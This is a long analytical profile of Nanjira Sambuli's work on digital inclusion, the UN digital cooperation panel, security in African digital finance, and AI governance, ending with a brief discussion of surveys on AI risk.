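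Her most contentious argument was against settling for limited access. Facebook's Free Basics app let people in 63 countries use selected websites without paying for data. In IPPR's *The new digital divide*, Sambuli accepted that the app's defenders were right "at surface level" that some internet was better than none, but argued that it could leave poor people, and women especially, with a permanently inferior service. She cited an investigation by Global Voices, an international network of writers, which found that the app collected users' data, carried little local content and steered people towards Facebook. India had rejected the app for breaching net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike.

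Sambuli preferred public places where people could access the whole web and learn to use it. These can do more for someone who lives nearby, but they have the problems with safety and opening hours that she raised about Kenya's hubs. A free app on a phone is at least available at home at night. Whether Free Basics was harmful depends on how many of its users would otherwise have paid for the full internet, and Sambuli's article has no figures on that.

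### The gap after 2020

The network's next large study, the Web Foundation's *Women's Rights Online*, came out in October 2020. Chair, Brudvig and Cameron led it with support from three colleagues, and Sambuli is not credited. The study drew on focus groups, interviews and a survey of almost 10,000 people in Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and Uganda. The gap between men and women in basic access was fairly narrow in three of the countries, but Ugandan men were 43 per cent more likely than Ugandan women to be online. The report also cited a worldwide figure of 21 per cent, which means women were about 17 per cent less likely than men to be online.

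The study's main advance was to measure "meaningful connectivity", which accounts for speed, data allowance, type of device and how regularly a person gets online. In Colombia the gender gap was 1 per cent for basic access but 17 per cent for meaningful connectivity. This supported Sambuli's worry about "some internet", since a woman with an old phone and a few megabytes is counted as a user in the same way as a man with a laptop and broadband.

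Mobile internet figures were more encouraging. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2020*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that women in low- and middle-income countries were 20 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet, down from 27 per cent in 2017. Africa remained well behind, and in 2025 allAfrica put the gap in sub-Saharan Africa at 32 per cent.

By then the Web Foundation had closed. Berners-Lee and his co-founder, Rosemary Leith, announced the closure in September 2024, saying that many other organisations now defended access to the web and that Berners-Lee would concentrate on Solid, his technology for giving people control of their own data. The scorecards remain a useful record of what governments were doing, mostly in 2016, but the foundation can no longer repeat them.

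### The High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation

While still at the foundation, Sambuli joined a panel that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up in July 2018 to propose ways for governments, companies, researchers and civil society to work together on digital technology. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity. Melinda Gates, of the Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, chaired it. Other members included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf of Google, the economist Jean Tirole, and ministers from Norway and Botswana. Sambuli was one of the few members from civil society.

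The panel worked for nine months. The United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* says members and staff consulted more than 4,000 people, visited technology centres in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley, and held workshops and online public meetings. The people consulted represented 104 states, 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations, among others.

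In June 2019 the panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. It recommended that every adult have affordable access to digital networks, and to digital financial and health services, by 2030. It called for policies to include women and marginalised groups, and for agreed measures of digital inclusion. It proposed regional and global "help desks" to advise governments and others on the effects of new technology. The panel also wanted a UN review of how human rights apply online, closer work between social media companies and human rights experts, and a global commitment on digital trust and security.

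On AI, the panel recommended designing autonomous systems so that their decisions can be explained, and holding humans accountable for their use. It proposed audits and certification to check systems against engineering and ethical standards, and opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. The panel left others to turn these principles into rules. It did not settle, for instance, how full an explanation should be or who should pay when an audited system caused harm.

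The panel could not agree on a single structure for international cooperation, or at any rate did not recommend one. It offered three:

- **Internet Governance Forum Plus** would strengthen the UN's existing annual forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. New units would develop policy proposals, speed up cooperation on particular problems and direct requests for help.
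- **Distributed co-governance** would copy the bodies that set the internet's technical standards. Voluntary networks of experts and interested parties would draft norms, and governments could then decide whether to adopt them as law.
- **A digital commons architecture** would treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource, a little like space or the high seas. Different organisations would lead work on different issues and meet regularly to compare results.

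The first was the easiest to start because the forum already existed, but it had the forum's lack of authority. The second could move faster than a treaty negotiation, though it would favour organisations that could afford to send experts to many networks. The third left the most to be negotiated later, including which resources counted as shared.

### Criticism, and Sambuli's account

The panel wanted a "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. Critics objected mainly to the power this gave companies, and some campaigners thought it let technology companies help write their own rules. In 2021 the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups, organised an open letter against a high-level multi-stakeholder body that Guterres had proposed after the panel reported. The letter's more than 170 signatories feared that large companies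 would dominate the body.

The UN replied that cooperation between governments remained essential and that the wider approach would complement it. The body Guterres eventually appointed, the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel, gives advice and cannot make rules, so companies cannot govern through it as critics had charged, but they can still influence its advice. The panel's own consultation included many more companies than civil society organisations, although that does not show whose views prevailed.

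Sambuli had raised a related concern, without mentioning the panel, in her World Economic Forum interview in April 2019, two months before the report came out. She argued that governments and industry should involve civil society from the first idea for a technology, instead of asking for its reaction afterwards, and should accept that this might slow things down. She also wanted funders to give civil society groups unrestricted money, which could pay for the staff they need to take part in consultations.

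Two years later, when she joined the Carnegie Endowment, Sambuli (2021) said in *New Scholar Spotlight* that on the panel she had "pushed to diversify the narratives" about digital technology and sustainable development. She meant the stories people tell about what technology can do, such as the claim that one invention will fix an intractable problem wherever it is used. She did not say which passages she had changed or whether the other members had agreed with her. The recommendations on women and on measuring inclusion resemble her work at the Web Foundation, but they also fit Melinda Gates's long-standing interests, and the UN presented them as the work of the whole panel.

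### What followed

Guterres appointed UN official Fabrizio Hochschild to refine the recommendations with governments, companies and others, according to ITU's *How we can foster digital cooperation in the 'age of interdependence'*. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reports that the panel's report became the basis for the Secretary-General's June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The roadmap took up the idea of strengthening the Internet Governance Forum and turned many of the panel's proposals into tasks for the UN. In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on closing digital divides, protecting rights online and governing data and AI. They negotiated its text themselves, so the panel influenced it indirectly. The compact included plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on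 AI governance open to all member states. The General Assembly agreed the terms for both in August 2025, and the first dialogue took place in July 2026.

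## Research and public views on AI at the Carnegie Endowment, since 2021

In a statement published when she joined the Carnegie Endowment in July 2021, Sambuli warned that stories about technology can oversimplify reality, because people's circumstances differ and affect how they use a new tool. As an example, she asked what had become of the contact-tracing apps of 2020, which were supposed to warn people that they had been near someone with the coronavirus. She gave no evidence on how well the apps had worked, so the example illustrates her view but does little to support it. Her later research provides better tests of that view, especially in mobile finance, where the promises are large and a failure can cost a poor family its savings.

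### Security in digital finance

The project she joined, CyberFI, dealt with digital financial inclusion, which means giving people without bank accounts access to payments, savings and credit through phones and other digital channels. An earlier Carnegie Endowment project had concluded that security needed to be part of these services from the start. CyberFI studied how African countries could bring more people into digital finance without exposing them to fraud and theft.

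African scholars wrote essays on particular countries and themes. Sambuli appeared with authors from South Africa, Nigeria and Cameroon at the launch of the first part of the series. She also co-wrote the paper that drew the project together. *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape* (Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma, 2024) used the essays and the project's meetings to compare the problems facing governments, small firms, consumers and donors.

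Several policies had backfired. Nigeria, citing security, made biometric identification compulsory for users of digital finance. This added another obstacle for poor customers, and the systems often failed and leaked data. After Ghana introduced a single national identity card, phone companies told customers to re-register their SIM cards with it, and the backlog left some at risk of losing their connection. In Tanzania, efforts to link village savings groups to banks increased the risk of debt because the banks marketed loans aggressively.

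Small firms make up about 90 per cent of African businesses, but regulators tend to write security rules with large banks in mind. In Cameroon, only 16 per cent of the financial technology firms in one survey said they safeguarded their apps, and 8 per cent tested them with simulated attacks. In 91 per cent of successful attacks on individuals in the region, criminals tricked their victims, for example with a fake prize or a call about a "mistaken" deposit.

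Anthony and colleagues recommended that donors find out where people were losing money before deciding what help to offer. People in Nigeria lost money mainly through mobile banking, while mobile money was the greater risk in Kenya and Uganda. They also wanted donors to go beyond general training and help pay for security specialists and software licences. They wanted governments to use regulatory sandboxes, as Zimbabwe had already done. These are controlled trials that let firms try out products and new rules before the rules become binding.

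Country studies can show well how a policy goes wrong, but not how often. One of the paper's headline figures also looks wrong. The paper puts Africa's losses from cybercrime at about $4 billion a year and says this reduces the continent's GDP by 10 per cent. Africa's annual output is well over $2 trillion, so $4 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of it. The case for better protection doesn't depend on that figure. In South Africa, victims of SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number, lost an average of more than $900 per incident in 2021.

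### Cyberattacks and elections in Kenya

In July 2023 a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan attacked Kenyan government systems. Africanews' *Kenya hit by record 860m cyber attacks in a year* (2023) reports that the attack disrupted more than 5,000 online services, including applications for passports, visas and driving licences. Semafor's *Kenya cyber attacks claimed by Sudan hackers* reports that President William Ruto had launched Gava Express, a programme to make government services easier to reach, the month before.

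A commentary that the Carnegie Endowment lists among Sambuli's work argued that Kenya had to restore public confidence in cybersecurity while it continued major digital projects. That seems right, though the outage was so disruptive partly because the online services had succeeded and millions of Kenyans were using them. The 860 million incidents Kenya's regulator counted over the year are weaker evidence of danger, since such totals usually include automated probes that do no damage.

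The Carnegie Endowment also held an event on the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions and data protection. The treaty took effect in June 2023, nine years after African leaders adopted it. The Carnegie Endowment called it the only cybersecurity convention in the world to combine these subjects in one legal instrument. African specialists in security and finance discussed what its entry into force would mean. Sambuli's list of work includes the event but does not give her role. CyberFI's findings suggest that the treaty's effect will depend on enforcement. Anthony and colleagues judged that Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria arguably had adequate cybersecurity policies but enforced or coordinated them poorly.

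Before Kenya's presidential election of August 2022, another commentary on her list argued that, whoever won, the country would need to strengthen its institutions, hold politicians to account and keep citizens involved after election day. Sambuli had worked at iHub on tools for spotting trouble around elections, but such tools could not fix the problems this commentary described.

### Foreign companies and imported systems

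In *Africa Is a Strategic Techno-Geopolitical Theatre*, published in June 2022, Sambuli (2022) asked whether African leaders would take advantage of the continent's importance in the global competition over technology. In May 2023, she and Nate Allen, an American security scholar, argued in Project Syndicate that American technology companies needed Africa for their future growth (Allen and Sambuli 2023). Little more than a third of Africa's 1.4 billion people were online, and its population was on course to reach 2.5 billion by 2050.

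In the full text, which IPS Journal also published as *Why US tech giants need Africa*, Allen and Sambuli argue that the companies had difficulties mainly because they disregarded what Africans want and can afford. An iPhone 14 cost $799, nearly half of sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person. Transsion, the Chinese company that makes nearly half of Africa's smartphones, sold phones for as little as $20. Content moderators in Nairobi had taken legal action over low pay and traumatic work. Facebook had for years ignored criminals who used its platform to lure Africans into domestic servitude. Allen and Sambuli concluded that companies would do better commercially if they worked with local firms, researchers and civil society groups and took users' safety seriously.

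The evidence on prices is stronger for Apple than for Google, whose Android software runs on Transsion's smartphones. The hope of winning African customers also probably won't make companies behave better. Facebook acted against the traffickers only after Apple, a more powerful company, threatened to remove Facebook's apps from the App Store, and the growth of the African market had little to do with it.

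Pressure from governments can help, but it also has drawbacks. Allen and Sambuli cited Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter in 2021, which ended after the company agreed to open a local office, pay taxes and cooperate with the security agencies. They presented the ban as part of a reaction to the companies' neglect of African concerns. But Nigeria imposed it after Twitter deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and it also cut off ordinary users.

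The article was also sympathetic to data localisation, rules that require companies to store data about a country's citizens inside that country. It acknowledged that such rules could be expensive and that governments could use them to undermine civil rights. To support the rules, it cited studies commissioned by the Internet Society, which found that keeping internet traffic local reduced prices and delays in Nigeria and Kenya. But a country can route traffic locally without dictating where companies store personal data, so the studies do not show that storage rules bring the same benefits. Ten months later, Anthony and colleagues listed localisation requirements among the obstacles to cloud computing, which could give small firms better security than they can afford to run themselves.

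In February 2025, Sambuli returned to the subject of imported systems as third author of *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a paper on whether such infrastructure would suit Africa (Sang, Munga and Sambuli, 2025). The term covers shared systems for identification, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies can build services. India is the leading example. It launched a national digital identity scheme in 2009 and an instant payment system in 2016, and the share of Indians in the formal banking sector rose from 25 per cent in 2008 to over 80 per cent in 2023.

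They found much to build on but also large gaps. About 85 per cent of African countries had national identity systems with digital features, yet close to half a billion people had no official identity document, and fewer than 40 per cent of Africans used the internet. They also drew on a 2024 assessment by the advisory firm AfricaNenda of how well 31 instant payment systems served the whole population. None reached the top level, nine were at the middle level, twelve met only basic requirements and ten fell short of those.

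Sang and colleagues advised governments to proceed with "careful consideration and prudence" and to build new systems around the ones people already used. Ghana, for instance, could extend the technology behind its interbank payment network to other government services. This would save money and keep a system that users know. The approach could also preserve a dominant company's position, since M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service that Sang and colleagues wanted planners to take into account, is a private business.

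### Statements on AI

Sambuli's recorded contributions on AI began before she joined the Carnegie Endowment. The Carnegie Council's page about her lists three podcasts from March and April 2021. One was about AI and ethics in Africa, and the other two came from online events on cooperation and inclusion in AI governance. *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI*, an article published that September, called joint efforts by governments, companies and civil society promising, provided that they meaningfully included everyone whose voice was needed. Critics had attacked the UN panel for taking the same approach.

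The Carnegie Endowment's list of her work also includes a commentary on AI and elections, published in late 2023 or early 2024, judging by its place in the list. The commentary described a growing fear that people would use AI to disrupt elections, and warned that the coming year might test democratic institutions as never before.

Her clearest statements on AI come from a panel of specialists that MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group ran in 2024. The panellists rated their agreement with a given statement on a five-point scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and explained their choice.

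By April 2024 the panel had considered whether organisations were "sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks". MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reported that 62 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed. Sambuli neither agreed nor disagreed. In her full answer, on her MIT Sloan Management Review panellist page, she expected large companies to be better prepared than small ones, which might have no risk team and no money to hire one. She also thought many organisations were still working out how AI affected them and had more immediate worries, such as cybersecurity and data protection.

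She asked how the risks of AI differed from those of other digital technology, and suggested that companies' existing assessments might already cover some of them. On the panel, David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation said most of the risks were not specific to AI, while Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova called them "in many ways unique". Both views can apply to the same company. A lender that uses AI to assess borrowers has the usual duty to protect their data, and its existing procedures should cover that. But it may also be unable to explain why the system turned someone down, which a standard cybersecurity check would not reveal.

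In June 2024 the panel considered whether organisations would be ready for the European Union's AI Act as its requirements came into force over the next 12 months. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* reports that 47 per cent of panellists thought they would not be ready, 33 per cent were neutral and 20 per cent thought they would. The article does not quote Sambuli. Another panellist, Yasodara Cordova of Unico IDtech, thought 12 months might be too short, particularly for small and medium-sized organisations. The EU later amended the law to allow more time, and OneTrust's *Navigating the EU AI Act* gives a revised timetable that runs to August 2028.

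Sambuli's latest known statement on AI dates from the second half of 2024, after the AI Act had entered into force on 1 August. The panel was asked about international agreement on codes of conduct and standards, and whether there was enough of it for global companies to put responsible AI into practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* gives the full result:

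| Answer | Share of panel |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 8.3% |
| Agree | 2.8% |
| Neither agree nor disagree (Sambuli's answer) | 16.7% |
| Disagree | 63.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 8.3% |

Her explanation was less neutral than her vote. She thought the many new codes agreed only on the surface, and she saw "fierce geopolitical competition" over how companies should apply them. She therefore argued that interpreting the codes involved politics as well as technical safeguards, writing that "the technological is political."

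Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai strongly agreed with the statement. He said companies already operated under conflicting rules in other fields, and called waiting for perfect alignment "a cop-out". This is a fair reply to a company that has done nothing, because such a company can adopt the strictest standard it faces and apply it everywhere. But it doesn't refute Sambuli's point. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore noted that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. A company still has to choose whose definition to use, and governments may object to its choice.

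### Would faster adoption be better?

Sambuli's caution about technology conflicts with a widespread view that waiting would hurt Africa. In *Kenya must act now to secure its future in Artificial Intelligence*, the Kenyan senator Karungo Thang'wa (2026) wrote that nations that hesitate over AI "risk being left behind". Ade Famoti of Microsoft Research gave a similar warning at a Kenyan university in May 2026, saying that Africa could not remain only a consumer of AI, according to JKUAT's *African Universities Called to Lead in AI-Driven Disruptions* (2026). Microsoft has a commercial interest in adoption, but the concern is serious, because countries that adopt a useful technology late lose its benefits in the meantime and may have less say in how it develops.

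Sambuli's own work contains some of the best evidence for speed. Kenya's central bank took a "test and learn" approach to M-PESA, which let it grow from a pilot into the service that supports much of the country's digital finance. Nigeria barred phone companies from providing mobile money until late 2021. If Kenya's central bank had insisted on settling every rule first, it might have denied millions of people a service they wanted.

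But the same paper describes the Central African Republic's attempt to build a national cryptocurrency in a country where internet access and electricity were scarce. The regional banking regulator and the International Monetary Fund resisted the plan and held it back. Kenya's M-PESA had started with a trial, so regulators could see what it did before it spread. Anthony and colleagues recommended sandboxes, which work in much the same way, so their position is closer to Kenya's approach than to Nigeria's ban.

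African governments are already making AI policy. In April 2025, 49 countries endorsed a declaration that included plans for a $60 billion fund, though Munga and Quansah noted in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (2025) that details of the fund had yet to emerge. They counted 15 national AI strategies and policies. They also reported that Africa had 3 per cent of the world's AI specialists and less than 1 per cent of its data centres, so for now rapid adoption would mostly mean using foreign systems. Officials at a meeting they described wanted AI made with and by Africans, and warned against copying other countries' policies.

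Other advocates of AI in Africa attach conditions too. In *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*, Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally (2026) hoped that AI could help countries skip stages of development but called for new kinds of partnership so that it benefits people. Philip Thigo is Kenya's technology envoy. In November 2026 the Gates Foundation's Africa head, Dr Basinga, warned against treating AI as an automatic response to every problem, according to Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). This warning is close to what Sambuli wrote in 2021.

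The harder it is for people to stop using a system, the more caution it needs. A farmer can delete an AI translation app she finds useless, but a compulsory identity check that wrongly rejects her could cut her off from her money, so the check needs much more testing before a government imposes it.

### Catastrophic risk

Sambuli has not discussed whether AI could cause a catastrophe in her published answers on the subject. The questions were about how companies manage risk and follow standards, so the omission does not show whether she considers a catastrophe likely.

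Later research bears on her question about what makes AI risk different. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that, on current trends, the specialists judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Nobody can check these judgements against a record of past catastrophes, but if they are even roughly right, a company's existing procedures for data protection and cybersecurity would leave out some of the most serious dangers.

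MIT Sloan also reports that the experts surveyed gave AI developers, governments and regulators the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, but considered users and other people affected by the systems the most vulnerable. Those best placed to reduce the risks therefore have less reason to do so than the people exposed to them, a mismatch that fits Sambuli's concerns about who gets a say.
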